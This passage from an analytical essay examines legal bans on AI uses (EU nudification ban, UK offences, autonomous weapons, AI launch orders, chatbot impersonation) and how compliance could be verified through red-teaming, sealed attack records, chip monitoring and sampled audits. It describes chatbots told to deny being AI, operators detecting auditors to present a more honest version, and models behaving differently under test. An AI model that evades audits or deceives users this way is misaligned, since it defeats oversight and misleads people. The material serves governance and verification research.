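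The company could also argue that it released a *model*, while Article 5 applies to *systems*. A model normally becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as an interface. The recital mentions open-source releases in discussing which corrections are reasonable, so the legislators evidently did not mean to exclude them entirely. But the article doesn't specify when a set of downloadable files becomes a system.

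### From a forbidden ability to a duty of care

A strict capability limit would also have removed image generators that film studios, advertisers and hospitals use. Early in 2026, in comments compiled by the Council of the EU (2026), Ireland supported a ban on systems that "enable" such images but asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences. Parliament's version in March exempted developers with "effective safety measures", according to Slaughter and May's *AI Omnibus update*.

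The final clause on safeguards turns the capability limit into a duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. A provider may sell a system that has the dangerous ability as long as it takes proper precautions, and harm alone does not mean that it has breached the duty. The recital lists measures such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse.

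This makes the ban much wider than one on purpose-built apps. Grok is a general chatbot, so a law against tools made for undressing people might not have covered it. The duty also needs no amendment when technology changes, because the recital uses the state of the art as the standard for safeguards. Entrevue reports that Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, expects the ban to at least make large companies think more about protective measures.

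The rule is less definite as a result. If people make a million attempts to get forbidden images from a model and its filters stop 99.9 per cent of them, a thousand images still get through. Under the article, safeguards must "reliably prevent" the outcome, whereas the recital accepts measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The provider's lawyers would quote the recital, but an article prevails over a recital if the two conflict. Even so, a court might read "reliably" as allowing some failures.

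A provider also can't be sure how long it will comply, because a filter that is adequate in December may be inadequate a year later if competitors have built better ones. Matching competitors isn't enough if the whole industry has poor filters, since the recital also requires that safeguards demonstrably work.

The ban is broad, but it is clear mainly for apps with an obvious purpose, although the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament called it "broad and clear" in *AI trilogue deal to ban AI nudifier tools*. Few things have a better claim to an absolute prohibition than child abuse material, but for general systems even that ban now involves judging what is reasonable.

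### Britain's offences for tools and users

British ministers planned narrower offences. One, which the government put into its Crime and Policing Bill in 2025, would ban making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a generator of child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The bill defined a generator as anything, including a program or electronic information, "made or adapted" for creating such images.

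This wording has no clause on safeguards, so it would not cover a general model with weak filters until somebody adapted the model. It would clearly cover the stranger who retrains an open model. He would be guilty of adapting it even if he never shared it, and anyone who knowingly kept a copy could be guilty of possession. The EU ban is weakest for such private copies.

For images of adults, the government said it would also use the bill to make it a crime for companies to supply tools "designed to create non-consensual intimate images", The Independent reported. A supplier could dispute what its tool was designed for. A separate offence avoids that problem because it applies whatever the tool was designed for. Since 6 February 2026, it has been a crime to create or request an intimate image of an adult without consent or a reasonable belief in consent, according to Mondaq. Previously, English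 law punished people who shared such images but not those who only made them.

Parliament has since passed the bill as the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Some of its offences, on possessing or publishing certain kinds of pornography, took effect on 6 November, according to PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026). This does not confirm the final wording of the offences on tools, or their start date, since parts of an Act can start on different dates.

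| Rule | Trigger | General model with weak filters | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban, providers | Forbidden purpose, or foreseeable images and inadequate safeguards | Covered | Applies since 2 December |
| EU ban, deployers | Professional use for the purpose of making the images | Covered when someone uses it for that purpose | Applies since 2 December |
| UK offence of creating intimate images | A person creates or requests one without consent | The offence applies to the person, whatever the tool | In force since 6 February |
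| UK bill, child abuse image generators | A tool made or adapted for the images | Outside, unless someone adapts it | Bill passed; start date unconfirmed |
| UK bill, nudification tools | Supplying a tool designed for the images | Probably outside | Bill passed; start date unconfirmed |

### Who may test the safeguards

A duty to have working safeguards has little effect if nobody is allowed to test them. Safeguards for images of adults are fairly simple to test. A tester can upload a photograph of a colleague who has agreed to it and see whether the app asks for proof of consent.

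There is no equivalent for images of children, because a tester who generated one could be committing a crime. In November 2025 the British government proposed using the same bill to let ministers authorise selected AI developers and child protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce abuse material. As with the offences on tools, the bill's passage doesn't establish whether this power is in force.

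The EU ban on systems that generate child abuse material has an exception where a "without right" defence applies under national law. According to the recital, this includes police work and legitimate red-teaming, in which testers check whether a system complies with the ban by trying to make it fail. Because the exception depends on national law, testers may be better protected in some countries than in others. Companies will probably do less of this testing where their lawyers are unsure whether it is protected.

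### Open models, medicine, art and overlapping laws

*Deepfake-Verbot ab 2026* objects that people can run open models on their own computers, which leaves no provider to hold legally responsible. The objection is right about private copies but less convincing about versions that people share or sell, since someone has to publish them and a website has to host them. According to UA.News, Bruna Martins dos Santos of the human rights organisation Witness wants oversight of the whole distribution chain, including app stores and payment services. This would make the tools harder to find, but it can't remove the copies of a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

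Developers of open models complain instead that they can't see how people use a downloaded copy or fix it afterwards. The recital partly addresses this by requiring only corrections that are reasonable given how the developer released the system. Developers can still remove material from the training data and test the model before release, when these precautions are most useful.

The ban still allows many medical and artistic uses. The recital exempts images of unidentifiable people, non-realistic artistic nudes, and medical simulations to which the patient has explicitly consented. Doctors may also use such systems to diagnose or treat a patient who can't consent, for instance in an emergency. Artists have less protection if their work is realistic. The ban allows a cartoon of a naked president but not a photorealistic version, even if it is obviously satire. Providers may also find it cheapest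 to refuse all nudity, which would deny art students access to lawful images.

Opponents can also argue that the ban is unnecessary because other laws already punish the images. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) counters that existing rules such as the Digital Services Act mainly address how images spread on platforms. By the time a platform removes an image, classmates or colleagues may have seen it. The ban also applies to the company that profits from the tool, while criminal law often applies only to the user. Where the ban and criminal law overlap, the recital requires states to respect the rule against punishing anyone twice for the same conduct.

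Belén Luna Sanz, a digital rights advocate, worries that victims will first have to prove that an image identifies them, Attack of the Fanboy reports. The researcher Silvia Semenzin would prefer to make whoever creates or shares an image prove consent. Such burdens of proof are a serious problem for a woman who complains about one picture, but they matter less in a case against a provider, because a regulator can test the system's safeguards without waiting for a victim.

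### The first days of enforcement

Companies that breach the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Reports from the ban's first days mention no fine and no order against a particular tool. The Commission did use the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps. Such requests can lead to investigations but don't imply that a company has broken the law, as Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* points out.

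Nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban took effect, according to a count by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, reported by UA.News. Eighty-one members of the European Parliament called on the Commission to investigate. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed regulators for the AI Act, and eleven other countries had only temporary ones.

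Those vacancies affect some systems more than others. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems from companies that also built the underlying model, and systems embedded in very large platforms, which would include Grok on X. A small undressing app built on another company's model would normally fall to a national authority. There may therefore be no authority ready to pursue the system that most plainly breaks the ban, especially if its owner is outside the EU.

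The Commission has also published draft guidelines on how to apply the ban and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. The ban already applies to providers of general models, but until the Commission adopts final guidelines, they have to judge for themselves what "reasonable and adequate" requires.

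## Checking compliance when permitted and forbidden systems look alike

A regulator can download an undressing app and find out in minutes what it does. Most of the other bans are harder to check because the forbidden system and its lawful counterpart may be the same machine. The difference may be a setting, such as a mode that lets a drone choose its own targets. It may be a prompt, since a chatbot may disclose that it is an AI until its operator adds a sentence telling it not to. It may also be only an order to staff. If a commander tells his officers to approve every target above a certain score, an inspector could examine every computer they use and find no change.

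### How quickly a lawful system can become a forbidden one

The danger of breakout, the quick move from a permitted system to a forbidden one, depends on how long the change takes compared with how long others need to notice and respond. Inspectors who visit every month will probably catch a breakout that takes a year but could easily miss one that takes an hour.

The last step in making a remotely piloted drone autonomous may take minutes. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a paper for a group of scientists who favour a ban, considered drones that can already find, track and rank targets but wait for a person to say "go". Converting one "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch". They expected an army to need extensive tests under full autonomous control before it had a powerful weapon, and thought it would struggle to hide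 tests on that scale. However, much of the preparation may be lawful. An army can openly test how well a drone recognises tanks as long as a pilot gives the order to fire, so it would only have to hide the tests in which the drone fires without that order.

A nuclear command system built around people would probably take much longer to convert. Engineers would have to connect the warning computers to the network that sends launch orders, replace the steps in which officers turn keys or enter codes, and test the result without firing anything, which could take years. But if a government had already built the connection and kept a human approval step in the middle, removing that step might take no longer than converting the drone. It could wait to do this until a crisis, when its rivals would have the least time to find out.

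An operator can put a chatbot that already converses well to a forbidden use by typing an instruction, which takes seconds and needs no other preparation. The operator can delete the instruction just as quickly or apply it only to some customers, so an inspector who arrived the next morning would find a chatbot that appeared to comply with the law.

### Five kinds of evidence

Some arms control treaties worked because inspectors could measure the weapon. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors told types of missile apart by the neutrons they gave off. AI has no equivalent measurement. Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible* that bomb bays, guns and weapon mounts are visible from outside, so a ban on *all* armed vehicles without a crew would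 be the easiest to verify. But around 40 countries own armed drones and will not give them up soon. A ban on only the autonomous ones would be harder to check by looking at the vehicle. Gubrud (2014) observes in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that a vehicle with neither a cockpit nor a radio link to an operator is presumably autonomous, but the presence of a cockpit or link doesn't prove that a vehicle can't also attack by itself.

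Inspectors could ask to read a weapon's software code, but even well-documented code can be hard to interpret, and a state may obscure or encrypt it. Altmann adds that armed forces would find such inspections much too intrusive, and that an army could upload a different version soon after the inspectors left. Inspection is more useful for image generators, because a regulator can demand a company's training data and filters, and the company usually runs the same version for all its customers.

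Records of operation, such as logs, instructions and messages, can show what a system did and what people told it to do. They are the best evidence for checking compliance with a ban on manipulation, because a chatbot's instructions and conversations may reveal its methods, while a persuasiveness score does not.

Testing a system's behaviour is easy for chatbots, since anyone with an account can ask one whether it is human. Testing also works for image generators, though the law limits testing for child abuse material. It works poorly for weapons, because no army wants a rival to learn how its drones react to a decoy.

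A system's effects can reveal a violation when victims complain, journalists investigate, or soldiers recover wreckage. Investigators can usually gather this evidence without the suspect's permission, but only after the harm has occurred.

Verification between states depends heavily on permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* separates methods that need little or no access from those that need the suspected state's approval and those that depend on rules about advanced hardware. Satellites belong to the first group, but their images show only physical objects. Inspectors need the state's approval to examine the software and most of the records, which distinguish a lawful system from a forbidden one here.

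| Ban | Most useful evidence | Who needs access | What access could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI launch orders | Physical separation of warning computers from launch controls; launch procedures | A rival's specialists, or a legislature's own inspectors | How to disrupt or pre-empt a launch |
| Autonomous weapons | Records of each attack | A treaty organisation | Tactics, sensors and the identity of operators |
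| Impersonation | Test conversations; the operator's instructions | A regulator, and for simple tests any customer | Business instructions and, if the regulator reads logs, private conversations |
| Manipulation | Instructions, conversations and the campaign's own experiments | A regulator with power to demand documents | Political strategy and what voters said |
| Sexual images | Tests of the safeguards | A regulator and authorised testers | Ways around the filters, and victims' photographs |

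The nuclear prohibition is the hardest to check, because giving inspectors access could itself make war more likely. A state that learned exactly how its rival sends a launch order might become more confident that it could block the order by attacking first. An inspector who could confirm only that two computers are not connected would learn much less, which is another argument for rules requiring physical separation.

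### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann's way around the software problem is to stop looking for proof that a weapon lacks an autonomous mode. They would check afterwards that a person ordered the attack. The proposal, as they set it out in 2013 and Altmann updated it in 2024, has five steps:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands she gave, a video of her hands on the controls, and codes that identify her and her commander. Her own country keeps the record.
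2. A "glass box", a device whose workings are public, stores a hash of the record and the time of the order. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from data. It changes if anyone alters a single bit, and nobody can reconstruct the data from it.
3. After the attack, the station sends its code to a second glass box on the drone, which has logged when the weapon fired. The order must come before the shot, and the code's arrival shows that drone and station were in contact.
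4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the hashes. A thief who stole them would learn nothing about the attacks.
5. Months later, the organisation chooses some attacks and asks for the full records. If a record produces the same hash as before, nobody has changed it since.

The organisation could choose attacks at random or because they looked suspicious. Altmann suggests two warning signs: a reaction that seems too fast for a person, and a swarm that splits into more groups than an army could plausibly have operators for. He expects the cost to be negligible, because armed forces already record remote attacks and hashing software is widely used.

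The main weakness is that a hash shows only that a record hasn't changed. If an army fed the glass box a fabricated video of an operator, the hash would still match a year later. The time stamps would force the army to fabricate the video quickly or in advance, but that is less of an obstacle now that software can generate convincing video. Gubrud and Altmann conceded that it is difficult to prove that a command came from a particular person, and Altmann still lists cheating among the problems that need systematic study.

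A weapon that destroys itself in an attack also destroys its glass box. Altmann proposes that it send its data to the control station just before impact, but a jammed drone can't do this, and drones that have lost their link are the most likely to have chosen their own targets. An army could also keep unregistered drones without glass boxes, though it would risk an enemy finding the wreckage of one.

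A government might claim to have lost the record in order to hide a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that other states can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could make the refusal itself a violation. Treating a missing record as a refusal would make it pointless to lose records on purpose, but it would also punish an army whose records were destroyed when its control station was bombed.

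Even an accurate record may not prove that a person exercised real judgment. An officer who approves 300 targets in an hour, an average of 12 seconds each, would appear in the video with her hands on the controls, and the time stamps would be in order. Gubrud and Altmann wanted to exclude such cases by requiring commanders to have enough information without relying on a machine's assessment, a standard that today's targeting software would fail. An investigator could at least use their records to check what was on her screen and for how long.

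The proposal also fits a stricter ban than the one under discussion in Geneva. It assumes that a person orders every attack, whereas the Geneva text would allow some weapons to choose targets within limits that people set beforehand. Those weapons would have no order to record, so a glass box could instead store the limits and the time of launch, and investigators could compare them with where the weapon struck.

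Reviewing the records would expose secrets too. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect human reviewers to learn more about a country's operations, staff and equipment than they need to judge compliance. Waiting years to review the records would make the information less sensitive, but rivals might not trust a state that proves its compliance so late. A program could review the records without showing them to anyone, if somebody managed to turn the laws of war into tests it can run.

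### What exists now for AI agreements in general

Much of the recent work on verifying AI agreements concerns the data centres where companies train and run the largest models. Advanced chips are physical objects, few companies make them, and inspectors can count them. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which might eventually be enough by itself:

| Layer | How it would work | State of development in 2025 |
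|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of what they run, for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but secure ones need research and perhaps new chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips | Needs development |
| Analog sensors | Sensors measure power use, and a trusted computer repeats some of the declared work to see whether the totals agree | Needs development |
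| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Could start soon, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon, but depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and hacking | Already exists, but third parties can't easily check the findings |

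Security features in chips could eventually leave the smallest margins for error, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around all three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Ordinary inspection is further along. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers visits to data centres possible now, though they are labour-intensive and can't be continuous. The paper also cites a scheme whose highest level of auditing adds short-notice visits, destroying sample chips to analyse them, and continuous monitoring for deception. The scheme's designers consider that level not yet feasible.

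Inspectors also need to know which buildings to visit. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and concluded that finding hidden chips would fail first as the computing needed for a violation fell. The research group Epoch AI had located facilities with only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large sites and could trace 15.7 million chips to an owner. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 advanced chips, but may miss smaller ones.

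Secrecy is becoming less of an obstacle, at least for companies. Confidential computing, a feature of some recent AI chips, lets two parties inspect a program and then run it on data that neither reveals to the other. Harack (2026) reports in *AI Verification* that the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated such an exchange. He thinks existing tools are probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on them against an attack by the United States or China. Protecting state secrets would take a few more years of work.

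Until then, states might need human inspectors, whose memories nobody can wipe. Harack and colleagues suggest letting an inspector study a model inside a sealed data centre in a neutral country and send out a single bit, meaning "compliant" or "not compliant". In the most extreme version, which they consider unworkable in most cases, the inspector would then live and work in isolation for years.

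### Drones, laptops and large chat services

Baker and colleagues limit their methods to activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. A drone's onboard computer and a laptop running a voice-cloning model are both far below that scale. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their analysis. An inspector could account for every large data centre in a country without learning whether the country's drones choose their own targets. The inspector could also miss a computer that is able to order a nuclear launch, because a small program with fixed rules could issue the order.

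Harack and colleagues examine weapons separately and consider four things a state could try to prove:

- **The AI can't fire the weapon.** Inspectors would have to study the weapon's design, which could help an enemy to defeat it. A computer elsewhere could also send the firing signal by radio.
- **The weapon has too little computing power for full autonomy.** This too reveals the design.
- **The weapon contains an approved model.** The state would have to prevent later changes, which Harack and colleagues call the software update problem. One solution would lock a single model into each device, but armies update their software often, and nobody is known to have built the necessary hardware.
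- **People used the weapon lawfully.** This leads back to sealed records.

They rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as verifiable to a "very limited" degree today and a "limited" degree after five years of serious effort, but they expect rules on data centres to go from unverifiable to verifiable in the same period. The difference is largely political. A company may let inspectors near its chips if the inspectors protect its secrets, but almost any detail of a weapon could help an enemy.

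The methods for data centres could still help with the bans on impersonation and manipulation, because popular chatbots and their operators' instructions are both in data centres. In one scheme that Harack and colleagues describe, a company would commit to a hash of each exchange before a verifier picked a random sample to examine, so the company couldn't alter the chosen exchanges afterwards. A program could search the sample for instructions to deny being an AI or to invent deadlines, without showing private conversations to an official. This would work for large services but would miss a fraudster who runs a small model at home.

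### What 299 conversations can show

Regulators don't have to wait for such systems to test a chatbot. Suppose it denies being an AI in 1 per cent of its conversations. The chance that a randomly chosen conversation contains no denial is 0.99, and the chance that two contain none is 0.99 × 0.99. After 299 conversations, the chance of having seen at least one denial is:

1 − 0.99^299 ≈ 0.95

If a chatbot denies being an AI in 1 per cent of conversations, an auditor who runs 299 random trials has a 95 per cent chance of catching it at least once. If she sees no denials, she has good evidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, but not that it is zero. A chatbot that denied being an AI once in 1,000 conversations would pass the same audit about 74 per cent of the time, and with a million conversations a day it would deceive about 1,000 people daily. The auditor would need 2,995 trials to have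 a 95 per cent chance of catching it. For rare failures, the number of trials needed for a 95 per cent chance is roughly three divided by the failure rate.

The trials must also resemble the conversations the regulator cares about. An auditor who typed "Are you an AI?" 299 times would learn only how the chatbot answers that question, and most people ask indirectly or not at all. She would need to vary the wording, the language and the chatbot's role in roughly the proportions found in real use. Models may also behave differently in tests than with real users, which makes a clean result weaker evidence. As Baker and colleagues point out, a dishonest operator might also recognise the auditor from her prompts or internet address and give her a more honest version of the chatbot.

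Random trials measure accidental failures, not deliberate misuse. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is with a fraudster's bot that has been told to claim to be human. Even if an auditor could sample from all conversations, a sample of 299 would have only a 0.3 per cent chance of including one with the bot. In practice she would test the ordinary service and never encounter it. In the romance-scam study, models given a human persona stayed in character in all 300 trials, so a very low failure rate without such instructions may be no guide to the rate with them.

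An auditor can add the fraudster's instruction herself and search for others that work. This is worth doing, but it no longer produces a percentage that applies to the public. Finding one that works shows that the model can be made to lie, but if she finds none, a more patient attacker still may. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* raises this objection to relying on low error rates.

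Nobody can run a similar audit of a nuclear launch system. A real trial would need a real crisis with working missiles, and a single failure could kill millions of people. A government could run 299 exercises with the missiles disconnected, but these would not be a random sample of crises, and a failure rate just below 1 per cent would not be reassuring. By the same calculation, showing that the rate was below one in a million would take about three million clean exercises. More importantly, the ban concerns who has the authority to order a launch. A system with an automatic mode could pass every exercise if that mode was switched off. An inspector would need to see how the system is connected and what orders its staff have.

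### Whether an unverifiable ban is worth having

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, concluded that "arms control of AI-enabled weapon systems is currently technically unverifiable". Altmann quotes this view and adds that the commission still wanted research into ways of verifying future agreements. It is harder to say whether states should sign a ban before they can verify compliance.

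Gubrud and Altmann point to bans that states regularly respect without any checks, including those on blinding lasers, expanding bullets, and weapons whose fragments don't show up on X-rays. Officers and engineers learn from a ban what their profession considers unacceptable, and contractors have less reason to invest in a weapon that no respectable army will buy. But armies lose little by giving up these weapons, since making fragments harder for surgeons to find doesn't help win a war. An autonomous weapon that reacts in a fraction of a second could decide a battle, so the precedents show only that bans without checks can work when the banned weapon offers little advantage.

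Military self-interest can favour restraint even when the temptation to cheat is larger. Commanders want predictable weapons, and a secret mode that crews have hardly practised with may fail when needed. Altmann also argues that if one important state deploys autonomous weapons, others will follow, and all of them will be less secure because two automated forces could escalate a crisis faster than people can stop it. A government that accepts this argument has a reason to keep the ban even if nobody is watching, but it also has to believe that its rivals accept the argument.

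Whistleblowers can do some of the checking that inspectors can't. Gubrud and Altmann propose requiring soldiers and citizens to report violations and refuse to take part in them. If each person who knows of a secret programme independently has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the yearly chance of exposure is about 64 per cent for a programme with 50 people and about 10 per cent for one with five. Developing and testing an autonomous weapon takes many people, but switching on a finished one may take very few. Whistleblowers are therefore much more likely to reveal the development and testing than the activation, provided that the earlier work is illegal and they can recognise it.

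The opposing argument is that such a ban would constrain only scrupulous states. In a country with a free press, an independent parliament and legal protection for whistleblowers, the government would probably have to obey. A government that jails whistleblowers could sign the same treaty and ignore it, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. The honest state would then be worse off than without a treaty, because it would have given up a weapon that its enemy secretly kept. Altmann accepts this reasoning and wants verification because even a state that signed in good faith may start to cheat if it can't rule out that others are cheating.

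Better verification might not persuade every opponent. Altmann observes that governments have sometimes used doubts about verification as a pretext for rejecting arms control they disliked. In 1999, the US Senate rejected the treaty banning nuclear tests, partly because of concerns about verification. The National Academies published reports on the technical questions in 2002 and 2012, but the United States has still not ratified the treaty.

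The objection that a ban puts scrupulous signatories at a disadvantage is strongest for autonomous weapons, where a secret violation could bring a large advantage in war. It is weaker for AI launch orders. Automatic retaliation deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, so a government that hides its system gives up much of the benefit, although it may still want the system as insurance. A signatory that kept people in charge would also lose little if its rival cheated, because it would still have its missiles and officers to launch them.

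A company that sells a banned consumer product, such as an undressing app, has to let customers find it, and a regulator can search for it in the same places. A fraudster will ignore a rule against impersonation, but honest companies don't become less safe by obeying it, as an army might by obeying a weapons ban that its rivals break. If the rule also required companies to build models that refuse to deny being an AI, the fraudster's work would be harder because he would have to find or retrain a model that will deny it.
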